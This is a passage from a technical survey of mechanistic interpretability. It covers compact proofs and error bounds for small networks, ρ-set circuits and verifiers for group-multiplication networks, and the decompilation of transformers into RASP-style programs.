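A random sample would estimate these accuracies faster and more precisely. Proofs are useful mainly when rare failures matter, but an average accuracy of 95% gives little information about them. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Filan raised this objection, and Gross replied that the proofs bound each group of inputs separately. We can therefore give more weight to the groups that matter most, or require every group to pass, but the bounds may get much worse.

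Gross also argued that we could use proofs to grade explanations that an AI system produces automatically. We need a grading method that the system can't cheat, and the length and tightness of a proof would provide one.

### Structureless noise

The attention scores in these networks come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the most important directions from each matrix and then had to bound what was left. The leftovers look like random noise, and multiplying them out shows that they hardly matter. In one network, they change the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85, whereas raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

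The proofs that take the least compute cannot multiply out the matrices, so they must bound the product using only its factors. The table shows how quickly such bounds grow.

| Method | Bound on the score difference | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
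| Take the worst case at each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, we can't rule out that the noise makes the network attend to 10 instead of 20. With a bound of 2,732, we can't rule out any mistake, since the numbers only go up to 63.

The bounds grow because they have to allow for the worst case, in which errors add up instead of mostly cancelling as random errors do. Each entry in a product of four matrices like these is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If each term were +1 or −1 at random, the sum would typically be about 181 in size, but in the worst case it would be 32,768, and each further matrix widens this gap.

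Gross and colleagues call this problem "structureless noise". An explanation can describe what a network's main directions do, but to rule out the worst case we also need a reason why the remaining numbers don't combine to produce it. The researchers found no such reason that took less computation to check than the multiplication itself.

### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

The Max-of-4 networks have no ReLU layer, which is usually the hardest part of a network to summarise. Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to the ReLU layer of pizza networks for modular addition. This layer doubles the angle of the midpoint between the points for the inputs a and b. Earlier work had confirmed this only by brute force.

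Yip and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons for p = 59. Most of its neurons respond mainly to a single frequency, and as before let w = 2πk/p for frequency k. Up to scale, neuron i then receives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)

and its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The angle φᵢ is the neuron's phase. The phase of the output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of the input, and the phases of different neurons are spread around the whole circle.

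The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons with this frequency, so we can move its size outside the ReLU. If we write s = w(a + b)/2 and t = wc, what remains is a sum over neurons of

(weight of neuron i) · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(t + 2φᵢ)

This is how we would estimate the area under a curve by cutting it into rectangles. Each neuron is a rectangle with the neuron's weight as its width and the value of the curve at φᵢ as its height. With many neurons, the sum approaches the integral

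∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π

We can work it out as follows:

1. Substitute θ = φ + s. The curve repeats after a full circle, so the limits can stay the same, and the integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ + t − 2s).
2. ReLU(cos θ) is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so integrate cos θ · cos(2θ + t − 2s) over that range.
3. Expand the second cosine as cos 2θ · cos(t − 2s) − sin 2θ · sin(t − 2s). The sine part cancels, because it has opposite values at θ and −θ.
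4. The rest is cos(t − 2s) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ, which equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). From −π/2 to π/2 this integrates to ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

The result is

(2/3) · cos(2s − t) = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c is the correct answer. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the curve shifts by half a circle. The doubled phase then shifts by a full circle and the integral stays the same, which is why the layer gives the same result for midpoints on opposite sides of the centre.

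When a = b = c = 0, for example, the integral is 2/3, or about 0.667. With 12 neurons at 30-degree intervals, the heights are 1 at 0°, 0.433 at ±30°, −0.25 at ±60° and 0 everywhere else. The heights add up to 1.366 and each rectangle is 2π/12 ≈ 0.524 wide, so the estimate is 0.715. With 24 neurons, the estimate is 0.678.

### Bounding the error without running the inputs

The slope of the curve never exceeds 2 in absolute value, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these differences over all the rectangles gives an error bound that holds for every input and takes a single pass through the neurons to compute. For N evenly spaced neurons, the bound is 2π²/N, which is about 0.2 for 100 neurons. For 12 neurons it is 1.64, more than twice the integral, although the actual error in the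 example was 0.05.

A second term covers the small differences between each neuron's output phase and twice its input phase. The whole calculation takes time linear in the number of parameters. Brute force would run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, which would take roughly 230 million multiplications.

The next table shows the results for the network's four main frequencies, as a fraction of the average size of the integral. A bound of 1 would be no better than assuming that the layer outputs zero.

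| Frequency | Actual error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 14 to 16 times the actual errors for frequencies 12, 18 and 22, and about 11 times for frequency 21. They are this loose partly because the neurons are unevenly spaced, so rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to prove this with little computation.

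The figures in the table are for only part of the ReLU. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2 and bounded the |x|/2 part, which accounts for the whole integral. When they bounded the complete ReLU, the result was slightly better than assuming zero for three of the four frequencies and no better for the fourth. They also left out several smaller terms, including biases and the paths that bypass the layer, so they have not yet proved a bound on the accuracy of the whole network.

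The researchers trained 150 more networks to see how common this method is. In 100 of the 151 networks, the main input and output frequencies matched at every neuron. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were small for 82% of these frequencies. For that 82%, the proven bounds were typically about half of what assuming zero would give.

The analysis took a lot of manual work, and Yip and colleagues say that it would need automated tools to be of practical use.

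### Compact proofs from crosscoders

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a compact proof automatically. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activations of many layers of a model as combinations of one shared set of features, with only a few active at a time. If the description were perfect, we could compute the model's output from the features without running the layers in between.

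To get a proof, we have to bound how far the real activations can be from the description. If the error after layer l − 1 is at most ε, the error after layer l is at most

K · ε + (new error in layer l)

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer could grow 1,024 times. This is the same compounding as in the Max-of-4 networks, and the bounds for a full model are again vacuous. Within a single ReLU layer they are not.

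Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron and the ReLU mixes them. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature strength there. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

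Even a tight bound of this kind would cover only the model's performance on a given dataset, not on all possible texts. Finding the proof also requires running the model on the whole dataset but, as with the gaps in the Max-of-4 proofs, this doesn't count towards the proof's length.

### Is the noise a problem with the method or the networks?

Gross and colleagues argue that "challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". On this view, a loose bound means the explanation is missing something. But they also speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't compound. If they are right, a bound can be loose even when our understanding is complete, and proof length is an unreliable measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which discusses what makes an explanation of a network good, cites compact proofs as an early attempt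 to measure simplicity and says the question of the right measure is still open.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-4, blames the demand for proof. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and treats compact proofs as a step towards alternatives. One alternative, which Gross and colleagues also suggest, is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. For the attention scores, such an estimate would presumably be much closer to 1.85 than to 97, but it would not be a guarantee.

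Gross would rather change the networks, and told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects to fine-tune them so that noise with no function disappears. A paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross was forthcoming that year. Some noise comes from parts of the network that do something useful elsewhere, so training can't simply remove it. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, but proving this for a particular set means checking every pair. Gross suggests replacing such vectors with ones chosen systematically, so that a general argument covers them all. He said he had found no "fundamental total obstacle" to larger proofs.

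Some evidence suggests that training can help. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used a different verification method to bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and an interpretable stand-in for it. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but GPT-2 itself was left unchanged.

For Max-of-4, the figures suggest that the method is mostly responsible. The noise in the attention scores is harmless, which we can prove by multiplying four small matrices. The bound becomes useless only when we try to avoid that multiplication. In a large model we would have to avoid it, and fine-tuning may then be the only way to get a useful proof. But the proof would apply to the fine-tuned network, and we would still need to show that the original behaves the same way.

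## Using a learned symmetry to shorten a proof (2023 to 2026)

If a network is exactly symmetric, a proof about one input also covers every other input that the symmetry connects to it. For the two-neuron network in the first section, this halved the domain. The saving is larger for small networks trained to multiply the elements of a finite group, where a symmetry that nobody built in reduces one step of the proof from 14,400 cases to one. Three teams described these networks in different ways, and so far only the third description has led to a useful proof.

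### Multiplying permutations

The main test case is S₅, the group of all 5! = 120 permutations of five objects. A permutation x moves the objects between five numbered places, where x(j) is the new place of the object in place j. The product xy means "first y, then x", and the order matters. If x swaps places 1 and 2, and y swaps places 2 and 3, then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 2, but yx moves it to place 3.

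The network receives x and y as two separate symbols and gives each of the 120 possible answers z a score, so there are 120² = 14,400 input pairs. It has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons:

score(z) = c(z) + Σ Uᵢ(z) · ReLU(Lᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(y)), summed over the neurons i

For each neuron, L, R and U are lists of 120 learned numbers, and c is a list of biases.

The task has a symmetry in each input. If we replace x with gx, the correct answer changes from xy to gxy, and if we replace y with yh, it changes to xyh. A network is bi-equivariant if all its scores, not just the highest one, move from one answer to another in the same way.

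To describe how the networks work, we need representations and cosets. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each group element x so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). For example, if we draw three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix. For five objects, we can use 5 × 5 matrices that reorder five coordinates. These all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so we can split off that direction and keep the other four dimensions. This gives the standard representation of S₅, which is irreducible, meaning that we can't split it further. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of them is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

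A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size. If we sort all 120 permutations by where they move the object in place 5, we get the five cosets of this subgroup. If we sort them by which object ends up in place 1, we get five cosets of the subgroup that leaves the object in place 1 where it is.

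### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices:

1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Use the ReLU layer to compute ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. Score each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, and the trace in the standard representation is one less. The latter is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap and lower for everything else, so z = xy gets the highest score. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case where the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

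In one S₅ network studied by Chughtai and colleagues, the traces of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with this fit reduced the loss by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. When the researchers removed the standard representation of xy from the hidden layer's output, the loss rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They worked out how the ReLU layer multiplies the sign representation's matrices, which are single numbers, but not how it multiplies the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation.

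Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and on S₆, which has 720 elements. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the ReLU layer multiplies matrices. Instead, each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In one of their examples, L depends only on which object x moves to place 1, and R only on where y moves the object in place 5:

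| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(x) if x moves k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(y) if y moves 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

L + R is zero when y moves the object in place 5 to some place k and x moves it from k to place 1, and nonzero for every other pair of inputs. The ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, but a second neuron with reversed signs covers those cases. One of the two neurons is therefore active exactly when xy doesn't move 5 to 1, and its output weights then lower the scores of the 24 answers that do move 5 to 1, relative to the other answers. There are 25 combinations of starting place and destination, and knowing which ones xy rules out is enough to identify xy.

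Over 99.2% of the neurons in 128 S₅ networks and 100 S₆ networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and they usually hardly varied within cosets at all. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

Stander and colleagues also explained why the traces fit the scores so well. The trace of the permutation matrix for xyz⁻¹ is the number of objects that xy and z move to the same place. This is also the number of these cosets that contain both xy and z, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce scores that look like traces.

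### Combining the neurons

Both explanations describe individual neurons correctly but leave much undetermined. The coset explanation requires L + R to be zero for certain pairs, but doesn't determine the output weights, the biases or the values of L + R for other pairs. The matrix explanation requires each neuron's weights to be a combination of the entries of ρ, but doesn't determine which combination.

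Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for these missing details. They fitted a combination of the entries of ρ to each neuron and found that the combination nearly always had the simple form L(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, for two vectors a and b. In the networks they could explain, all neurons for the same representation shared the same a. The vectors b formed tight clusters, and multiplying by any ρ(x) moved each cluster centre onto another. They call a set of vectors that ρ permutes in this way a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In a network trained on S₄, they found a ρ-set made up of the four corners of a tetrahedron.

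The circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set. Up to scale, its weights are

L(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, R(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, U(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

For the standard representation, we can treat the coordinates of a as the heights of the five places. The neuron for destination i and starting place j then receives the height of the place from which x moves an object to i, minus the height of the place to which y moves the object in j. With heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, destination 1 and starting place 5, this is the neuron in the table above. So the coset neurons are also ρ-set neurons, and the new information is that all 25 use the same heights.

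More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's list of weights has the ρ-set form if and only if it satisfies both earlier descriptions, which means it is a combination of the entries of one irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

Computing the sign takes only two neurons. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s) = |s − t| = 1 − st, so the ReLU layer multiplies the two signs.

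### Why the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹

Adding up the neurons gives the score from one ρ-set:

f(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′), summed over all b and b′ in the set

We can remove x and y from the ReLU by relabelling the vectors:

1. Let u = ρ(x⁻¹)b and v = ρ(y)b′. Because ρ permutes the set, u and v run through the same vectors as b and b′, only in a different order.
2. The matrices are orthogonal, so bᵀρ(x)a = uᵀa. Also, aᵀρ(y)b′ = aᵀv. The input to the ReLU is therefore aᵀ(u − v).
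3. Since b = ρ(x)u and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)v, the output weight contains bᵀρ(z)b′ = uᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)v = uᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v.

The result is

f(z) = −Σ uᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v · ReLU(aᵀ(u − v)), summed over all u and v in the set

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination q = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Replacing x with gx and z with gz leaves q unchanged, and so does replacing y with yh and z with zh. The circuit is therefore bi-equivariant, and so is any sum of such circuits. The combination q is the identity exactly when z is the correct answer, xy.

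In the standard representation, uᵀρ(q)v is 4/5 if q moves the place of v to the place of u and −1/5 otherwise. The −1/5 adds the same constant to every answer's score. Apart from this constant, the score is minus a penalty, which is the total height that objects gain when q moves them upwards. For the correct answer, q is the identity, which moves nothing, so the penalty is zero. If the five heights are all different, any other permutation moves at least one object upwards, so its penalty is positive.

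With three objects and heights 1, 0 and −1, the penalties for the six possible values of q are:

| q | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Identity | 0 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Either of the two rotations of all three places | 2 |

For each of the 36 input pairs, the six answers get these same six penalties in some order, and the correct answer always leads by exactly 1. The trace would give all three swaps the same score, but this circuit doesn't. A fit to the traces explains 80% of the variance in this example, so it makes sense that the fit of Chughtai and colleagues was good but not perfect.

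Wu and colleagues prove that the score is highest at the identity for the standard representation and others like it, but not for every representation. We don't need such a theorem to prove something about a particular network, because we can calculate the scores.

### The verifier

The proof has to apply to the trained network, which is only approximately symmetric. As with the error term in the two-neuron example, Wu and colleagues prove the property for an exactly symmetric network, then bound the distance between that network and the trained one. Their verifier program takes as input the weights, the group and the proposed explanation of each neuron.

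1. It checks that each set of vectors really is a ρ-set, that the neurons share the same a, and that every pair of vectors has the same total weight.
2. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the circuit exactly.
3. It runs the idealised network once, with the identity as both inputs, and records the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score. By symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs.
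4. For each pair, it bounds how much of this lead could disappear in the real network.
5. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the bound. The real network must answer these correctly, so their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

As in the Max-of-4 proofs, a wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false.

To save computation in step 4, the verifier avoids calculating all 120 scores for each pair. Let h be the output of the hidden layer in the real network and h̃ the output in the idealised one, with output weights U and Ũ. The difference between their scores, apart from the biases, is

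Uh − Ũh̃ = (U − Ũ)h + Ũ(h − h̃)

No entry of (U − Ũ)h can be larger than the length of the longest row of U − Ũ times the length of h, and a similar bound holds for the second term. The verifier calculates the lengths of these longest rows once. For each pair it then needs only the lengths of two lists of 128 numbers, the largest difference between the biases, and the change in the correct answer's score.

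For a group with |G| elements and a network with m neurons, brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³, because it calculates |G| scores for each of |G|² pairs. The verifier takes time proportional to m|G|². It still visits every pair, but the symmetry reduces the work for each one and lets the verifier find the idealised network's lead in a single run.

### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, each on 40% of the input pairs. The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Across all 100, the proven lower bounds on accuracy averaged 50.4%, while true accuracy averaged 100%. Most of the bounds were either close to 100% or exactly 0%.

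Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 55 fitted the ρ-set explanation and 45 did not. The average bound for the 55 was 91.7%. Those 55 account for the whole overall average, so the bounds for the other 45 must have been about 0%.

For networks this small, brute force is better in practice because it gives the exact accuracy in about two seconds. The verifier's advantage should grow with the size of the group. S₆ has six times as many elements as S₅, so with the same number of neurons, brute force would take about 216 times as long and the verifier about 36 times as long. Neither figure includes the time to find the explanation. An automated procedure finds it, but the clustering step is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the procedure several times per network and kept the explanation that gave the best bound.

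They also built a verifier for the coset explanation. It averages each neuron's input weights within cosets and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. The accuracy bound was 0% for all the networks. The idealised networks gave the correct answer a lead, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was always larger than that lead. This was true even though the researchers had trained the networks for this test without biases, which the coset explanation doesn't mention and which would have made the distance larger still.

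### The networks that didn't fit

In some of the 45 networks, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron. The relabelling fails for these networks because the choice of a still depends on x and y after step 1. They also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Wu and colleagues propose that sharing one a is better because it gives the correct answer the same lead on every input. Morwani and colleagues had shown that, in a related type of network, solutions with the largest possible margin have this property.

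For the standard representation, such a network could still be accurate. If each of the 25 neurons has its own five heights, then for the correct answer each relevant neuron subtracts the height of a place from itself, and the penalty is still zero. But the penalties for wrong answers now vary with x and y, and some may disappear. So we can no longer work out the correct answer's lead on every pair from its lead on one.

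Other networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs b and b′. In the standard representation, if the neuron for destination i and starting place j is missing, the network does not penalize answers for moving j to i. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the pizza networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral.

Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Giving the A₅ networks 256 neurons made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues have only preliminary results for groups whose representations need complex numbers.

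### Why interventions hadn't settled the question

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by changing the networks, and all the effects matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so the coset explanation can't apply. The next table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over 128 networks of each kind.

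| Change | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Swap left and right input weights | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100 | 99.69 |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0 | 0 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

Every change affected both kinds of network in the same direction. The absolute-value test can't separate the explanations, although Stander and colleagues had considered it especially informative because it reduced the loss and the matrix explanation gave no reason why it should. In the ρ-set circuit, as in modular addition networks, only the |t|/2 part of ReLU(t) matters. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores in both, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

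An intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, but several explanations may predict the same result. A high accuracy bound is stronger evidence in favour of an explanation, because the verifier can produce such a bound only if the real network is close to the idealised network.

### Why a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation

The coset explanation is correct about individual neurons. Even the networks that didn't fit the ρ-set explanation had neurons that were constant on cosets, but the bound was 0% for all of them. The bound depends on both the explanation and how it is turned into a proof, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also prove that the coset explanation would guarantee perfect accuracy if the weights met some extra conditions, but the trained networks don't meet them closely enough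 for the proof to work.

The result also depends on which property we try to prove. Wu and colleagues used the ρ-set explanation to bound both the accuracy and the loss of the same networks, but the loss bounds were not meaningful.

Gross and colleagues had argued that difficulty in proving something reflects a gap in understanding, and the 45 poorly explained networks support this. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to discover how those networks differed. But about ten of the 55 networks that fit the explanation also had bounds below 95%, so a weak bound is a reason to look more closely at a network but doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong for it.

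### Which representations does training find?

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the representation algorithm has been proved correct, but that the evidence that trained networks use it is empirical. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved part of this empirical finding for every finite group. They extend their earlier analysis of modular addition to networks with squared activations, trained on all pairs. If the starting weights are random, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different) with probability 1. The matrices describing its weights have rank one, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same pattern in ReLU networks.

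The proof uses an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small. It also treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't show that the vectors b of different neurons form a ρ-set, which the verifier requires. The researchers' proof that sufficiently wide networks reach perfect accuracy covers only commutative groups, in which xy = yx, though their experiments suggest that the result also holds for other groups.

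It is harder to predict which representations a network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and found the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation. They had expected the two to be equally common because both have dimension 4. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the smallest ρ-set, since a full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

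| Representation | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The six-dimensional representation, whose full circuit wouldn't fit into 128 neurons, didn't appear in any of the 50 networks.

In the very wide S₄ networks of He, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, representations with more dimensions were more common. Random starting weights contain more of a representation with many dimensions, which gives it an advantage from the start of training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the neuron count, because the S₅ networks had few neurons to spare and were trained with a penalty on large weights, while a very wide network has enough neurons for every circuit. Levine lists as an open problem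 how the likelihood of each representation of a given group depends on the width of the network and the strength of the weight penalty.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the task to products of more than two elements and analyses how the representations emerge when training starts from very small weights. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) examines whether we can detect concepts such as the identity, subgroups and commutativity inside the trained networks.

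*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) adapts the representation explanation to multiplication modulo a number with no repeated prime factors, such as 6. The numbers modulo 6 don't form a group under multiplication, because we can't undo multiplication by 2, which takes both 1 and 4 to 2. But some parts do form groups. For example, 2 and 4 form a group with 4 as the identity, since 2 · 2 = 4, 2 · 4 = 2 and 4 · 4 = 4. A verifier that relies on undoing x and y, as the one for S₅ does, would need a separate argument for each such part and for products of numbers from different parts.

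## Decompiling transformers into programs (2021 to 2026)

The programs that MIPS extracts from recurrent networks update a few variables in a loop. In each layer of a transformer, by contrast, attention heads move information between positions in the input, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, who had earlier extracted state machines from recurrent networks, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language based on these two steps.

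A RASP variable holds one value for each position. For the input "cat", one built-in variable holds the symbols c, a and t, and another holds the positions 0, 1 and 2. Programs combine variables with three kinds of operation:

- "select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition
- "aggregate" gives each position the average of a variable over the positions marked for it
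- element-wise operations apply a function at each position separately

Attention can carry out the first two, and an MLP can carry out the third. To reverse "cat", we select position 2 − i for each position i and aggregate the symbols. We select only one position each time, so the average is the symbol at that position, and the result is t, a, c.

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. This gave researchers networks whose algorithms they knew in advance, and several groups trained models to turn Tracr's networks back into RASP code. But Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, while ordinary training tends to store many variables in overlapping directions. A method that reverses Tracr may therefore fail on a trained network.

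### Networks designed to be read as programs

One solution is to restrict the network before training it, as Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen did in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Their network stores each new output next to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them, so variables never overlap. Each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each head or MLP reads only certain variables, which are selected during training. A head is then a rule that maps the value at the current position to the value to look for elsewhere in the input. An MLP has so few possible inputs that it can be written as a look-up table.

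Gradient descent requires choices that can change gradually, so the network begins with a probability for each option, and training concentrates the probability on one of them. The researchers then keep only the most likely option for each choice and translate the network directly into Python. They tested the method on sorting, recognising balanced brackets, finding names in text and classifying text, and the networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

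Allowing only a fixed set of values rules out much arithmetic. *Weights to Code* (January 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which stores ordinary numbers instead. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each MLP consists of small units that usually read two numbers and return one. As in the 2023 method, training gradually sharpens the choices of what to read until they are discrete.

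To extract the program, *Weights to Code* treats the two parts differently:

1. For each head, it tests two hypotheses on recorded attention patterns. Either the head copies from a fixed distance back, or it copies the largest or smallest value in a window of recent positions.
2. For each MLP unit, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a short formula that fits them.
3. It starts from the output, ignores variables with very small weights, and substitutes the definitions backwards until only the input is left.

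For example, to compute the parity of the last two bits, one head can copy the previous bit b, and one unit can compute a + b − 2ab, where a is the current bit. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise.

Some heads matched neither hypothesis, but they were redundant or had almost no effect on the output. On discrete tasks, extraction worked about as well as MIPS. It also worked on tasks whose intermediate values vary continuously, which MIPS can't handle. Because the formulas are fitted to recorded values, the program only approximates the network, whereas the translation of Friedman and colleagues follows its rules exactly.

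Changing the restrictions on the architecture led to different programs for the same task. The extracted algorithm therefore depends partly on how the researchers designed the network, and an ordinary transformer may learn a different one.

### Translating an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) take transformers trained in the standard way, translate each whole network into a very long program, and then shorten the program. Their language, D-RASP, differs from RASP mainly in that "select" gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and "aggregate" takes an average weighted by the exponentials of the scores, as attention does.

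The translation relies on the fact that a transformer's initial vectors come from two tables, E for symbols and P for positions. Let x be a list with a 1 for the symbol at some position and 0 for all other symbols, and let p do the same for the position itself. The residual stream there starts as Ex + Pp. An attention head with matrices Q and K then gives positions i and j the score

(Exᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Exⱼ + Ppⱼ)

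Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of symbols and positions. The term for two symbols contains the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column per symbol. We can read from it how strongly, say, an "a" attends to a "b". The dimensions of the residual stream, which may number 256 and mean nothing individually, no longer appear.

This also removes a weight symmetry. Applying an invertible matrix g to the residual stream changes E to gE, Q to Qg⁻¹ and K to Kg⁻¹, but leaves the product EᵀQᵀKE the same. Two networks that differ only by such a change therefore have the same table of scores.

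Layer normalisation is an obstacle to decompilation because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, a nonlinear operation. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice the replacement is an approximation, and it fails for some networks.

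### Sixteen million lines

The translation is far too long to read because it needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the heads. The program starts with two variables, the symbols and the positions. With four heads per layer, each variable adds four new ones, one for each head that can move it, which multiplies the number of variables by five. If the MLP then processes each of these separately, the number doubles. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by 10, giving 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four.

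Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it compares. The fourth layer can read 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 · 2,000² = 16 million lines. Adding the lines for the other layers, plus two for each of the 20,000 variables, gives 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues report the same number for a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The same count gives their figure of 56 lines for a one-layer network.

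To shorten the program, they attach an adjustable gate to each part and train the gates to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. They prune whole groups of lines in the first rounds and expand only the groups that remain, so they never write out the full program.

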